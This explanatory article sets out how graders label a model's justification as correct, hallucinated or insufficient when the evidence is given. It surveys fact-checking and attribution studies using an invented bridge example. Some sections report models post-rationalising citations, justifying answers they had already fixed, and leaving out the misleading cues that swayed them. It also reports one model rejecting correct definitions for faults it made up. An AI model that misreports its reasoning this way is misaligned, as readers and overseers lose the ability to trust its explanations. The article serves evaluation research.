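# Classifying model justifications as correct, hallucinated or insufficient when the evidence is given

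## The parts of a grounded task and the three labels

In a grounded task, a language model must answer from a text, an image or a record it is given. Graders judge the output against this evidence, not against their own knowledge of the subject. Many systems also ask the model to state its reasons, which are called the justification here and a rationale or explanation in many papers. The justification can be flawed even when the answer is correct. Graders therefore check whether the evidence supports the reasons and whether the reasons are enough to support the answer, then label the justification correct, hallucinated or insufficient.

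One kind of grounded task is question answering over a passage, in which the model reads one or more documents and answers a question about them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collects step-by-step reasoning from ten models on questions that require chaining facts across Wikipedia passages and on logic questions from admission and civil service exams. Another kind is fact-checking, in which the model receives a claim and returns a verdict on it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), an early large dataset for this task, contains 185,445 claims that annotators made from Wikipedia sentences and other annotators then marked as supported, refuted or "not enough info". In a third kind, a system writes an answer of several sentences and attaches sources to them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports how people and a model graded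 such answers from 45 submissions to TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems.

### Evidence, answer and justification

Fact-checking data shows most clearly that the evidence, the answer and the justification are separate. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) covers 4,568 real claims and records, for each one, questions and answers backed by web sources (the evidence), a verdict (the answer), and a short text on how the evidence leads to the verdict (the justification). One annotator gathers the evidence and gives a provisional verdict. Another, who has not seen the original fact-checking article, writes a justification and a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat both steps, and if they still differ, the claim is dropped. This procedure tests the evidence, which is probably incomplete if it leads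 the second annotator to a different verdict.

An invented example is easier to work with than a real fact-check. The passage reads: "The bridge opened in 1932. It was closed to lorries in 1987 after cracks were found in the north pier." The question is "Why was the bridge closed to lorries?", and a model answers that the north pier had cracks. The answer is right. The model might justify it in any of these ways:

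- "It was closed after cracks were found in the north pier." This justification is correct. The evidence supports all of it, and it is enough to establish the answer.
- "It was closed to lorries in 1987." This one is insufficient. The passage supports it almost word for word, but a reader who had only this sentence would know when the closure happened and not why.
- "A 1986 ministry inspection found the cracks." This one is hallucinated. The passage mentions cracks, but no ministry, no inspection and no 1986.

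The passage does not rule out a ministry inspection, but a justification can be hallucinated without conflicting with the evidence. A single claim (a statement that a reader can check by itself) is enough if the model presents it as based on the evidence and the evidence does not support it.

Even the correct justification requires some interpretation. The passage says the bridge closed after the cracks were discovered, but the question asks why it closed. Almost anyone would read "after" as giving the reason, but that is still an interpretation, and projects differ in how much of this they allow. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators not to use world knowledge. Given a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" is labelled "not enough info", because she could hold two citizenships. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let justifications rely on common sense.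 If 33% of a group had been vaccinated by January 31, a justification may reason that 50% by the next day is unlikely. An annotator following the stricter rule could hesitate to accept that the passage gives the reason for the bridge's closure.

### What a right answer leaves open

All three bridge justifications accompany the same right answer, so a score that counts right answers treats them as equal. Readers need to tell them apart. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that the justification is often a person's main signal for deciding whether to trust the answer. Someone who reads about the ministry inspection may also look for the report or repeat the detail to others.

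In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked a verifier model to judge answers and justifications separately on 100 questions. They held the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the justification. With the original justifications, the verifier accepted both the answer and the justification every time. When a key name, date or relation in each justification was replaced with a wrong one, the verifier still marked the answer as supported in 90% of cases but accepted only 12% of the justifications. This shows that a verifier can accept an answer while rejecting its justification, but because the errors were planted, it doesn't show how often models make such errors unprompted. To measure that, Zhang and Wu also read 100 unaltered justifications and found 11 with errors of this kind.

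An unsupported answer can be right by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tests models on prompts that leave out a value they need. The experimenters complete each prompt in two ways that the model cannot tell apart, one that makes its answer right and one that makes it wrong. Of 64 cases in which the model needed more evidence, 21 ended in an unsupported answer, and 11 of those 21 were right. The near-even split comes from the design, so it doesn't estimate how often unsupported answers are right in ordinary use. Pham and colleagues, who did not use this design, found that 49.5% of the reasoning traces in their test set with at least one step that strays from the evidence still reach the right answer. They picked the test set from traces on which model judges had disagreed, so the figure may not hold for reasoning traces in general.

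People make the same kind of mistake. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of their own annotated examples, only 4 had the wrong label. In most of the faulty examples, the label was right but the sentences the annotator had selected as evidence were not enough to support it.

Some benchmarks therefore give credit for a verdict only when the evidence is right too. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built reached 50.91% accuracy on verdicts alone, and 31.87% when a "supported" or "refuted" verdict also needed the correct sentences. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) reports that a 2025 contest on Schlichtkrull and colleagues' data counts a verdict only if the score for the retrieved evidence passes a threshold. Such rules are a real improvement, but they test which evidence the system found, not how the system used that evidence.

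*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim, a program checks that each quotation exists in the evidence, and a third model judges what it establishes. In one condition, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the system quoted a line about "a prank website called React 365" from an unrelated news story and returned the verdict "refuted". The quotation passed the check because it did appear in the evidence. When the relevant evidence was present, 77% to 81% of the system's decided verdicts were correct, depending on the models used. The researchers treat those figures as an upper bound on the share of decided verdicts that the quoted findings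 justify.

### Two senses of "faithful", and factual correctness

Researchers use "faithful" for two different properties. An output is faithful to the evidence if the evidence supports everything in it. It is faithful to the model's reasoning if it reports the considerations that actually produced the answer. Pham and colleagues call these context faithfulness and process faithfulness, and point out that a step can have either without the other. A third property, factual correctness, is truth about the world, whether or not the evidence includes it.

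The bridge example shows the difference between them. "It was closed to lorries in 1987" is faithful to the evidence because the passage states it. If the model based its answer about cracks on how often old bridges have them, and cited the passage only afterwards, its justification is not faithful to its reasoning, even if every word of it is in the evidence. If a ministry inspector really did find the cracks in 1986, the third justification is factually correct but still hallucinated.

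An annotator who sees only the passage and the output cannot see what produced the answer. The three labels therefore cover whether the justification is faithful to the evidence and whether its reasons suffice. Judging whether it is faithful to the process that produced the answer requires different instructions. For instance, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) warns its model judge in the prompt that a chain of reasoning can be factually correct at every step and still be unfaithful.

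Confusing faithfulness to the evidence with factual correctness has measurable effects. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria out formally. Let R be the reference text, and let c stand for a claim in the output:

- Under the faithfulness criterion, the output counts as hallucinated if R ⊭ c for at least one claim, which means that R does not establish c.
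- Under the factual criterion, it counts as hallucinated only if, for at least one claim, R ⊨ ¬c (R contradicts c), or c is a specific, checkable claim and is false.

The faithfulness and factual criteria give the same result for a right answer with nothing added, a right answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a right answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the factual one. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with the output of seven model judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's labels agreed better with the human labels when the prompt asked about factual correctness than when it asked about faithfulness. So some apparent judge errors arise because the judge was asked to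 apply a different criterion from the one the human labelers used. The study covers general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target when the evidence is given.

### Other ways of cutting the categories

Each of these projects divides up the faults somewhat differently. The closest match to the three labels comes from Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), who studied model explanations of why 84 scientific claims misrepresent the studies they cite in *Beyond Verdicts*. When a model's reasoning differs from the human expert's, they first check whether the cited study supports each part of it. If it does, they check whether the reasoning is relevant and sufficient. They then classify it as a valid alternative, ungrounded, or grounded but inadequate, which correspond well to correct, hallucinated and insufficient,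 respectively. Reasoning that matches the expert's skips these checks and has its own category.

Elsewhere the lines run differently:

- Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, give factual steps one of four labels (fully supported, partly supported, contradicted, unsupported) and judge the logic of the chain separately. An inference from a false population figure can therefore pass as logically correct.
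- *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) treats invention and omission as two faults that annotators mark independently, so one response can have both.
- *FaithBench* (2024) ranks summaries by severity, from consistent through benign and questionable to unwanted.
- The guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reserve "hallucination" for false or unsupported claims that the model presents as fact. A wrong answer that comes with signs of uncertainty counts as an ordinary error.
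- *VeriTrail* (2025) merges "refuted" and "insufficient evidence" into a single label, "not fully supported".

The three-way scheme reflects what such label sets have in common, but it is not an established standard. Two of the older sets appear often enough that it is useful to translate between them and the three labels. Thakur and colleagues apply a support scale to a sentence and its cited passage, and Thorne and colleagues apply verdicts to a claim. The table applies both sets to the bridge justifications and to an added one that gets the year wrong.

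| Justification | Three-way label | Support scale | Verdict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was closed after cracks were found in the north pier." | Correct | Full support | Supported |
| "It was closed to lorries in 1987." | Insufficient | Full support | Supported |
| "A 1986 ministry inspection found the cracks." | Hallucinated (unsupported) | Partial support | Not enough info |
| "It was closed to lorries in 1978 after cracks were found in the north pier." | Hallucinated (contradicted) | Partial support | Refuted |

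The translation first fails for insufficient justifications, which get the same labels as correct ones. The labels in both older sets describe how a statement compares with a source, but not whether it answers the question. A project that reuses them will not find insufficient justifications unless it adds a check for this.

"Not enough info" means that nothing in the source settles the claim. It is the easiest label to misread because it sounds like "insufficient", which describes the justification rather than the evidence. In the table, "not enough info" applies to the ministry inspection, which is a hallucination. A model can also give an insufficient justification when the evidence is sufficient, as it could with the bridge passage, which settles the question.

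The support scale also has gaps. It has no label for contradiction, so the wrong year and the invented inspection both count as partial support. Thakur and colleagues define "no support" as a passage that is completely irrelevant to the sentence, so that label doesn't fit a passage that contradicts it. They also automatically give "no support" to any sentence without a citation, so the correct bridge justification would get that label if the model did not cite the passage.

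None of the three labels covers conflicting evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth verdict for this, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. If a second document gave repainting as the reason for the closure, one source would support the justification about the cracks and the other would contradict it. An annotator with only three labels would need a further rule to decide which label to use.

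## Correct justifications, and correct answers with faulty ones

A correct justification meets two conditions: the evidence supports every claim in it, and the claims together establish the answer. To write this out, let E be the evidence, c₁ to cₙ the claims in the justification, and a the answer as a full statement, such as "The bridge was closed to lorries because the north pier had cracks". If ⊨ means "establishes" and ∧ means "and", the conditions are:

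- Support: E ⊨ cᵢ for every claim cᵢ.
- Sufficiency: c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⊨ a.

Annotators check support first, because a justification that fails it is hallucinated whether or not its claims would have been enough. The four combinations give these labels:

| Support | Sufficiency | Label | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct | "It was closed after cracks were found in the north pier." |
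| Yes | No | Insufficient | "It was closed to lorries in 1987." |
| No | Yes | Hallucinated | "The ministry closed it to lorries because of cracks in the north pier." |
| No | No | Hallucinated | "A 1986 ministry inspection found the cracks." |

The invented inspection fails both conditions, since the sentence never mentions the closure. The invented ministry order is easier to mistake for a correct justification because it explains the closure completely, and a reader has to check the passage to find that it mentions no ministry.

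In a correct justification, the evidence establishes the claims and the claims establish the answer, so the evidence establishes the answer too. A correct justification therefore cannot accompany an answer that is wrong by the evidence, unless the evidence contradicts itself. The other three pairings of a right or wrong answer with a correct or faulty justification are all possible. For example, a model can defend a right answer by citing an inspection it invented. Annotators still report wrong answers with correct justifications. This may happen because the evidence is false, or because each step looks reasonable to a human reader while the whole chain falls short of proof.

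Some rubrics are slightly stricter. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a model judge compares two explanations of the same answer. It checks for grounded facts, valid inferences and an absence of gaps, which is close to support and sufficiency, but it must also treat irrelevant steps as a fault. If support and sufficiency are the only conditions, a correct justification remains correct when "The bridge opened in 1932" is added to it.

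### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test of support that annotators can apply to ordinary sentences, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system must supply a source P along with its statement s. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm "According to P, s".

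Many outputs don't fit into that sentence as written. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, "25 years old" is a good reply, but it is a fragment. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and makes sense without the conversation (linguists call it an explicature), such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

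Annotators first see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the output. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information in the output.

The source stays hidden at first because readers tend to fill in a vague sentence from whatever is in front of them. For example, if the justification is "It had cracks in it", someone with the passage open will read "it" as the north pier, while someone without the passage will probably think it means the bridge.

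Skipping the first step, which checks whether annotators can understand the output, can make a bad system look better than it is. Rashkin and colleagues tested versions of T5, a language model from Google, on 200 conversational questions each. Annotators could understand 43.0% of the outputs from the small version without task-specific training, and they judged 82.6% of those attributable. After training on the task, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. The two versions' attribution scores are fairly close, but multiplying the percentages from the two steps shows that about 36% of the untrained version's outputs were both understandable and attributable, compared with 87% for the trained one.

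AIS covers support but deliberately leaves out sufficiency. Under its guidelines, annotators ignore whether a response answers the question. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, one model replied with a list of bands. The source named the same bands, so annotators marked the reply as attributable. "It was closed to lorries in 1987" passes AIS for the same reason.

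AIS also differs from the support condition in that annotators judge whole outputs rather than individual claims. Rashkin and colleagues chose this approach partly because statements that a source supports individually can mislead together. Both claims in "Cracks were found in the north pier. The bridge opened in 1932" are supported, but their order suggests that the bridge opened with cracks in it. An annotator who splits a justification into claims should still read it as a whole.

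### How much inference to allow

Some cases are easy. If a source says only that the New York subway opened in 1904, annotators following the guidelines reject a response that says "late 1904". Other cases need arithmetic or background knowledge. For example, a source might list running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the response might give 558 minutes for the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but an annotator also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the total refers to the theatrical editions.

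Judgments also differed when a response gave a fuller name than the source did. One response credited John Mayer with founding a charity. The source called the founder only "Mayer", although it mentioned "John Mayer items" further on. The annotators accepted the response, but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, did not. In a similar case, where the source never gave Ann Veneman's first name, three of five annotators rejected the response.

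Rashkin and colleagues want annotators to apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond the text. They also suggest asking whether the writer of the source would agree with the interpretation. These two instructions can conflict on the bridge passage, where a strict reader might reject "because of the cracks" but the writer would almost certainly accept it.

The word "after" does not by itself establish a cause. If the bridge had closed to lorries "after the summer holidays", nobody would conclude that the holidays were the reason. Readers infer a cause in the original because they know that piers carry the load, that cracks weaken them and that lorries are heavy. A rule against all background knowledge seems too strict for ordinary question answering, because it would exclude this inference. The evidence would then not establish the answer, and no justification from this passage could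 be correct.

An annotator who insists on quotation still has to infer "because" from "after". If the model quotes "after cracks were found", the quotation is supported without inference, but the annotator needs that step to judge it sufficient. The paraphrase "because of the cracks" is trivially sufficient, but needs the same step to count as supported. Using a codebook that allows the inference for sufficiency but not for support, annotators would label the quotation correct and the paraphrase hallucinated, although both express the same thought. The codebook should allow the same inferences for both conditions.

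A reasonable rule would accept an inference if nearly any reader would make it without looking anything up, the writer of the source would agree with it, and it adds no new particulars. This rule would accept "because of the cracks" but reject "because the pier was close to collapse", since the passage doesn't indicate how bad the cracks were. Projects will differ on which inferences to accept, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses the framework.

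### Fitting the answer and fitting the evidence

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, measured the two conditions separately on models that are now long obsolete. Their "factuality" asks whether an explanation is grounded in the input, and "consistency" asks whether it entails the model's answer. They used 250 test examples from each of three datasets:

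- Synthetic puzzles, in which the model combines two short facts. Automatic rules judged the explanations, and a factual explanation had to match sentences in the input exactly.
- Questions that combine facts from two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs added. Ye and Durrett read and labelled these explanations themselves.
- Pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the second follows from the first. Ye and Durrett labelled these for consistency only, because many of the explanations rest on common sense that the input cannot confirm.

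An explanation can support its answer without matching the evidence. In one puzzle, the input includes the facts that Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician, and that Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor. Asked who calls a governor, the model replied, "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." The answer would follow if Nicholas were a governor. Consistency compares the explanation with the answer, while factuality compares it with the input, so an explanation can pass one check and fail the other. A model that explains after answering has to justify what it has already written, and it can't do that with true statements if the answer is wrong.

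The results for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, follow this pattern. When it answered the puzzles first and explained afterward, 54.8% of its answers were right, 51.6% of its explanations were factual and 95.2% were consistent. In 89.6% of cases, a factual explanation came with a right answer or a nonfactual one with a wrong answer. With 250 examples, these percentages give the following counts.

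| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual explanation | 120 | 9 |
| Nonfactual explanation | 17 | 104 |

The answer was right for 93% of factual explanations and 14% of nonfactual ones. Much of this gap arises because an answer must be right if its explanation is both factual and consistent, and nearly every explanation was consistent. The rest is due to the design of the puzzles, which left the model few shortcuts to a right answer. Even so, 17 of the 137 right answers came with an explanation that the input did not support.

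When the model explained first, factuality matched correctness less often, in 66.5% of cases. In this setting, 72.8% of the explanations were factual but only 64.8% were consistent.

On the two-paragraph questions, again with the explanation first, the published percentages imply that only 3 right answers had a nonfactual explanation, while 47 wrong answers had a factual one. Ye and Durrett found at most 22 inconsistent explanations in the whole set, so the judges must have found at least 25 of those 47 both factual and consistent. This would be impossible under strict entailment if the evidence supports only one answer, but the judges only required the answer to follow "as perceived by a human", and that looser standard probably explains some of these cases. A nonfactual explanation was therefore a strong sign of a wrong answer on this task, stronger than a factual explanation was of a right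 one.

### Right answers with wrong reasons in newer models

Models much better than those of 2022 can still give a right answer with a faulty justification. One reason is that a model may be able to produce the answer without the reasoning it writes down. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests this by making a model answer mathematics problems with no written reasoning. The right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. A model that can find the answer this way can state it at the end of a derivation that does not lead to it.

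*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* also tests justifications separately from answers, by giving models a question and its correct answer, with or without supporting evidence, and asking them to explain why the answer is correct. The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require chaining facts together and include reference reasoning to compare the explanations with. The explanations often failed to match the reference, even for questions the model could answer without help. Supplying the evidence substantially improved the explanations on HotpotQA, but the effect on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent.

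The faulty explanations left out key facts or contained flawed or irrelevant reasoning. However, an explanation that differs from the reference may still be correct, because a question can have more than one valid line of reasoning.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) had people code models' answers and reasons together. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a falsified version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key terms. Six model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged each definition true or false and explained why. The researchers then coded 200 explanations per configuration, 1,200 in all, with equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts.

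The share of right verdicts with wrong reasons ranged from 0% to 20% on correct definitions and from 0% to 12% on falsified ones, depending on the configuration. Each of these percentages is based on 50 explanations, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of the falsified definitions with reasoning on and 96.2% with it off, so a score based only on verdicts would show almost no difference between the two settings. With reasoning on, none of the sampled right verdicts had wrong reasons. With it off, 16% of those on correct definitions did, and 12% of those on falsified ones.

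A tendency to reject definitions explains some of this. GPT-5.2 without reasoning also rejected 83.7% of the correct definitions, often for faults it had made up. A model that rejects nearly every definition will be right about most of the falsified ones, whatever reasons it gives.

Ejaz and colleagues also found wrong verdicts with accepted reasoning, a pairing that the two conditions exclude. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrongly rejected a correct definition, the coders accepted its reasoning in 62% of cases, because the critique was coherent and accurate but held the definition to too strict a standard. Under the definitions used here, such a justification is insufficient, since an accurate remark about a definition does not establish that the definition is wrong. The study shows that a verdict and its reasoning can differ in correctness. It does not measure how often models misreport evidence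 they are given, because the models had no passage to work from and relied on what they had learned in training.

In one example, the standard defines "standby redundancy" by reference to a failure "in a primary element", and the falsified version omits those words. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the falsified definition, but its explanation put the primary element back in. Human annotators can also fill a gap in a justification from background knowledge, especially when they know the subject well, and then label the justification correct because of something it does not contain.

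*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tests how a model, LLaDA-8B, defends a verdict that is known to be wrong. LLaDA-8B starts with a blank output of fixed length and can fill the positions in any order, so Devasier could insert the wrong verdict first and let the model write the justification around it. The claims and evidence came from the development set of AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset by Schlichtkrull and colleagues.

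In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56% the model rationalised the wrong verdict, through logical errors (37%), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%). Devasier drew up these categories after reading about 50 justifications, and another language model then assigned the justifications to them.

The invented facts are hallucinations in the sense used here. For example, the model gave a wrong date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, although the evidence contained no dates. Some of the logical errors look more like insufficient justifications. The evidence for one claim stated that Jammu and Kashmir had never been on the UN Security Council's agenda, and the model concluded that it had been removed from a UN list of disputes, which does not follow. If the split between invented facts and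 logical errors holds beyond this one small model, a grader who only checks facts against the evidence will miss most of the bad justifications for wrong answers.

### Faithfulness to the model's reasoning

The three labels do not show whether a justification is faithful to the model's reasoning, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone. Suppose the prompt contains the bridge passage and the remark "A colleague thinks it was the cracks". The model answers that the north pier had cracks and quotes the passage, so its justification is correct. If the model gave that answer because of the colleague's remark, the justification is not faithful, but the output would be exactly the same. To find out, an experimenter has to change the prompt and run the model again.

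Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make the same argument about citations. A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany may have taken the answer from the document it cites, or it may have learned the answer in training and then added a matching document as a citation. They call the second case post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

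Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model. They took four words from a cited sentence in the model's answer, added them to a retrieved passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a cartoon's plot summary, the model cited the summary instead, even though the original article was still available.

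This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two Wikipedia-based datasets, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on web text. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are there. An annotator who checks support carefully should still catch the error in the Joker case, because four stray words do not establish who played the part, but would find no error in the Berlin case.

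Explanations of medical answers have the same problem. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, gave three models 8,627 multiple-choice questions, each with one misleading sentence added. The sentence was either a made-up clinical finding that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was right. The assertion was more effective, leading GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, to choose the wrong option 49% of the time, compared with 21% for the made-up finding.

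For 1,153 of the questions, a model judge then checked whether the models mentioned the sentence. For the two models that show their full reasoning trace (the text they write before responding), 2% to 19% of the traces did not mention it. The responses a user would see omitted it far more often.

| Model | Responses that omit the made-up finding | Of these, chose the wrong option | Responses that omit the assertion | Of these, chose the wrong option |
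|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10% | 9% | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 15% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 2% | 87% | 61% |

Most responses that left out the made-up finding had not followed it, but most that left out the assertion had followed it. An annotator who sees only the response therefore cannot tell whether it followed a misleading sentence that it does not mention.

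To look for influence that the models never mention, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model chose the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times from each point. The chance of reaching the wrong option typically passed one half about a third of the way through the trace with the made-up finding, and about 70% of the way through with the assertion. The reasoning text therefore passed on the sentence's influence without mentioning the sentence. However, there were no matching traces from unaltered questions, so the later rise may partly reflect that models often settle on an answer late.

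Some researchers take the omission of such a cue as proof that an explanation is unfaithful, while others hold that a trace can leave out a cue and still report the reasoning faithfully. The text can also help identify misled decisions. A model that read the traces of gpt-oss-120b and had a description of typical signs caught 78% of the misled decisions, with false alarms on 5% of the clean ones. The best result from responses alone was 32%. The description came from the same data, so these figures may be too high for new cases.

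Readers also can't tell from the order of the finished text whether the verdict came out of the reasoning. Devasier tracked how LLaDA-8B filled in its output and found that it settled its verdict within the first few steps, even when the instructions put the justification first. The justification still affected the verdict. When Devasier fixed the justification in place and left only the verdict open, accuracy was 97.1% with human-written justifications and 57.3% with the ones the model had produced for wrong verdicts.

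### What a reader can still check

For many purposes, a reader does not need to know how the model arrived at its answer. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Someone who wants to know why the bridge closed to lorries can find the sentence about the cracks in the passage and decide whether it answers the question.

Ye and Durrett showed that such checks can improve accuracy. On the synthetic puzzles, they went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The explanations were useful even though the model wrote them after its answers and so could not have used them to reach those answers.

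Explanations for the puzzles were unusually easy to check because a program could look for exact sentences. For the sentence pairs, Ye and Durrett used word overlap as a rough substitute. Adjusting the model's probabilities with the explanation score gave 68.5% accuracy on these pairs, compared with 65.4% for an adjustment without it.

The argument is weaker when readers cannot check for themselves. Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical sources, which can be too complex to check easily. Readers may then take a citation as a sign that the model relied on the source, even when the citation is unfaithful and the model did not.

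Even a careful reader usually checks only what the model has cited. If a second document attributed the closure to repainting, a model that gave the cracks as the cause could quote the first document and leave out the second. Each quoted claim would be supported by that document, and the reader would have to search the rest of the evidence to find the conflict.

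## Hallucinated justifications

A justification is hallucinated if the model presents at least one claim as resting on the evidence and the evidence does not support it. This can happen in two ways. If E is the evidence, c the claim and ¬c its denial:

- The evidence contradicts the claim if E ⊨ ¬c.
- The claim is unsupported if E ⊭ c and E ⊭ ¬c, so the evidence settles it neither way.

In the bridge example, the wrong year (1978 instead of 1987) is a contradicted claim, and the 1986 ministry inspection is an unsupported one.

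Annotators can prove a contradiction by pointing to a sentence in the evidence, but they must read all of the evidence to be sure that a claim is unsupported. That takes seconds for the bridge passage, but in a long document an annotator who misses one sentence may label a supported claim as invented. The difference also matters to readers because a claim that contradicts accurate evidence is false, whereas an unsupported claim may turn out to be true.

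### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers call the two kinds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of news articles. In their definition, an intrinsic hallucination manipulates information in the source, and an extrinsic one adds information that a reader cannot directly infer from it. They found hallucinations of one kind or the other in more than 70% of the summaries.

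Later papers define the terms by whether the source conflicts with the claim. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) defines intrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the evidence and extrinsic ones as unverifiable from it. This usually gives the same result as the original definition, but not always. "Cracks were found in the north pier in 1932" combines details that are all in the bridge passage, so it is intrinsic in the original sense. But the passage does not rule out that cracks were found earlier, so the claim is unsupported and therefore extrinsic in the later sense. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this ambiguity.

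An extrinsic claim is one that the source neither establishes nor contradicts, so it can be true. Valjakka and colleagues treat its truth as a separate question, which arises only after an annotator has found the claim extrinsic.

### Conflicting and baseless content

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also divide hallucinations by how easy they are to see. They collected 17,790 responses from six models, which answered questions from web passages, described restaurants and bars from business records and customer reviews, or summarised news. Annotators marked the exact words at fault and sorted them into four types: evident or subtle "conflict" (contradicted claims) and evident or subtle "baseless information" (unsupported claims).

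An evident conflict is easy to verify, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, while a subtle one changes the meaning through word choice. Baseless information is evident when it is a fabricated detail, and subtle when it is an inferred detail, an opinion or an assumption that goes beyond the source.

| Type | Example from Niu and colleagues | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the injured went to hospital by road; the response has a team airlifting them. | "It was closed to lorries in 1978." |
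| Subtle conflict | Tables are hard to get because the restaurant is always crowded; the response puts it in a crowded area. | "It was closed to all traffic in 1987." |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway; the response adds delivery. | "A 1986 ministry inspection found the cracks." |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe calls for onions; the response makes them cooked onions. | "It was closed to lorries after dangerous cracks were found." |

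All four bridge examples are hallucinated under the three-way scheme. Rating their severity may help a developer decide what to fix first, but the distinction between evident and subtle is hard to apply. One published example of subtle baseless information is a happy hour "from 4 pm to 7 pm", where the source praises the happy hour without giving times. Those times are at least as specific as the invented delivery service, which counts as evident.

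Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. A check for contradictions alone would therefore miss most of the hallucinations in this collection.

Some of the baseless content arose because models often treated an empty field in the business records as a "no", as if a missing Wi-Fi entry meant that a restaurant had no Wi-Fi. This error accounts for 1,642 of the 14,289 passages that annotators marked, including 209 of the 354 that they marked in GPT-4's business descriptions. In the bridge example, the same error would be to claim "Nobody was hurt" because the passage mentions no injuries.

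### True claims that the evidence does not contain

If the ministry did inspect the bridge in 1986 and find the cracks, the claim about the inspection is true but unsupported by the evidence given. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a claim a hallucination and, if so, whether it is a fault.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls the extra detail a "factual hallucination" and notes that it could lead to better summaries. Someone who asks why the bridge closed to lorries might well want to know who found the cracks.

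Niu and colleagues take the stricter view and count these claims as hallucinations, because models often get detailed facts wrong. This is partly because their training data may be out of date. Developers therefore usually tell models not to add facts that the retrieved documents do not support. Annotators tagged claims that might be true, such as the name of a local officer or a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards, so anyone who prefers the lenient view can filter them out.

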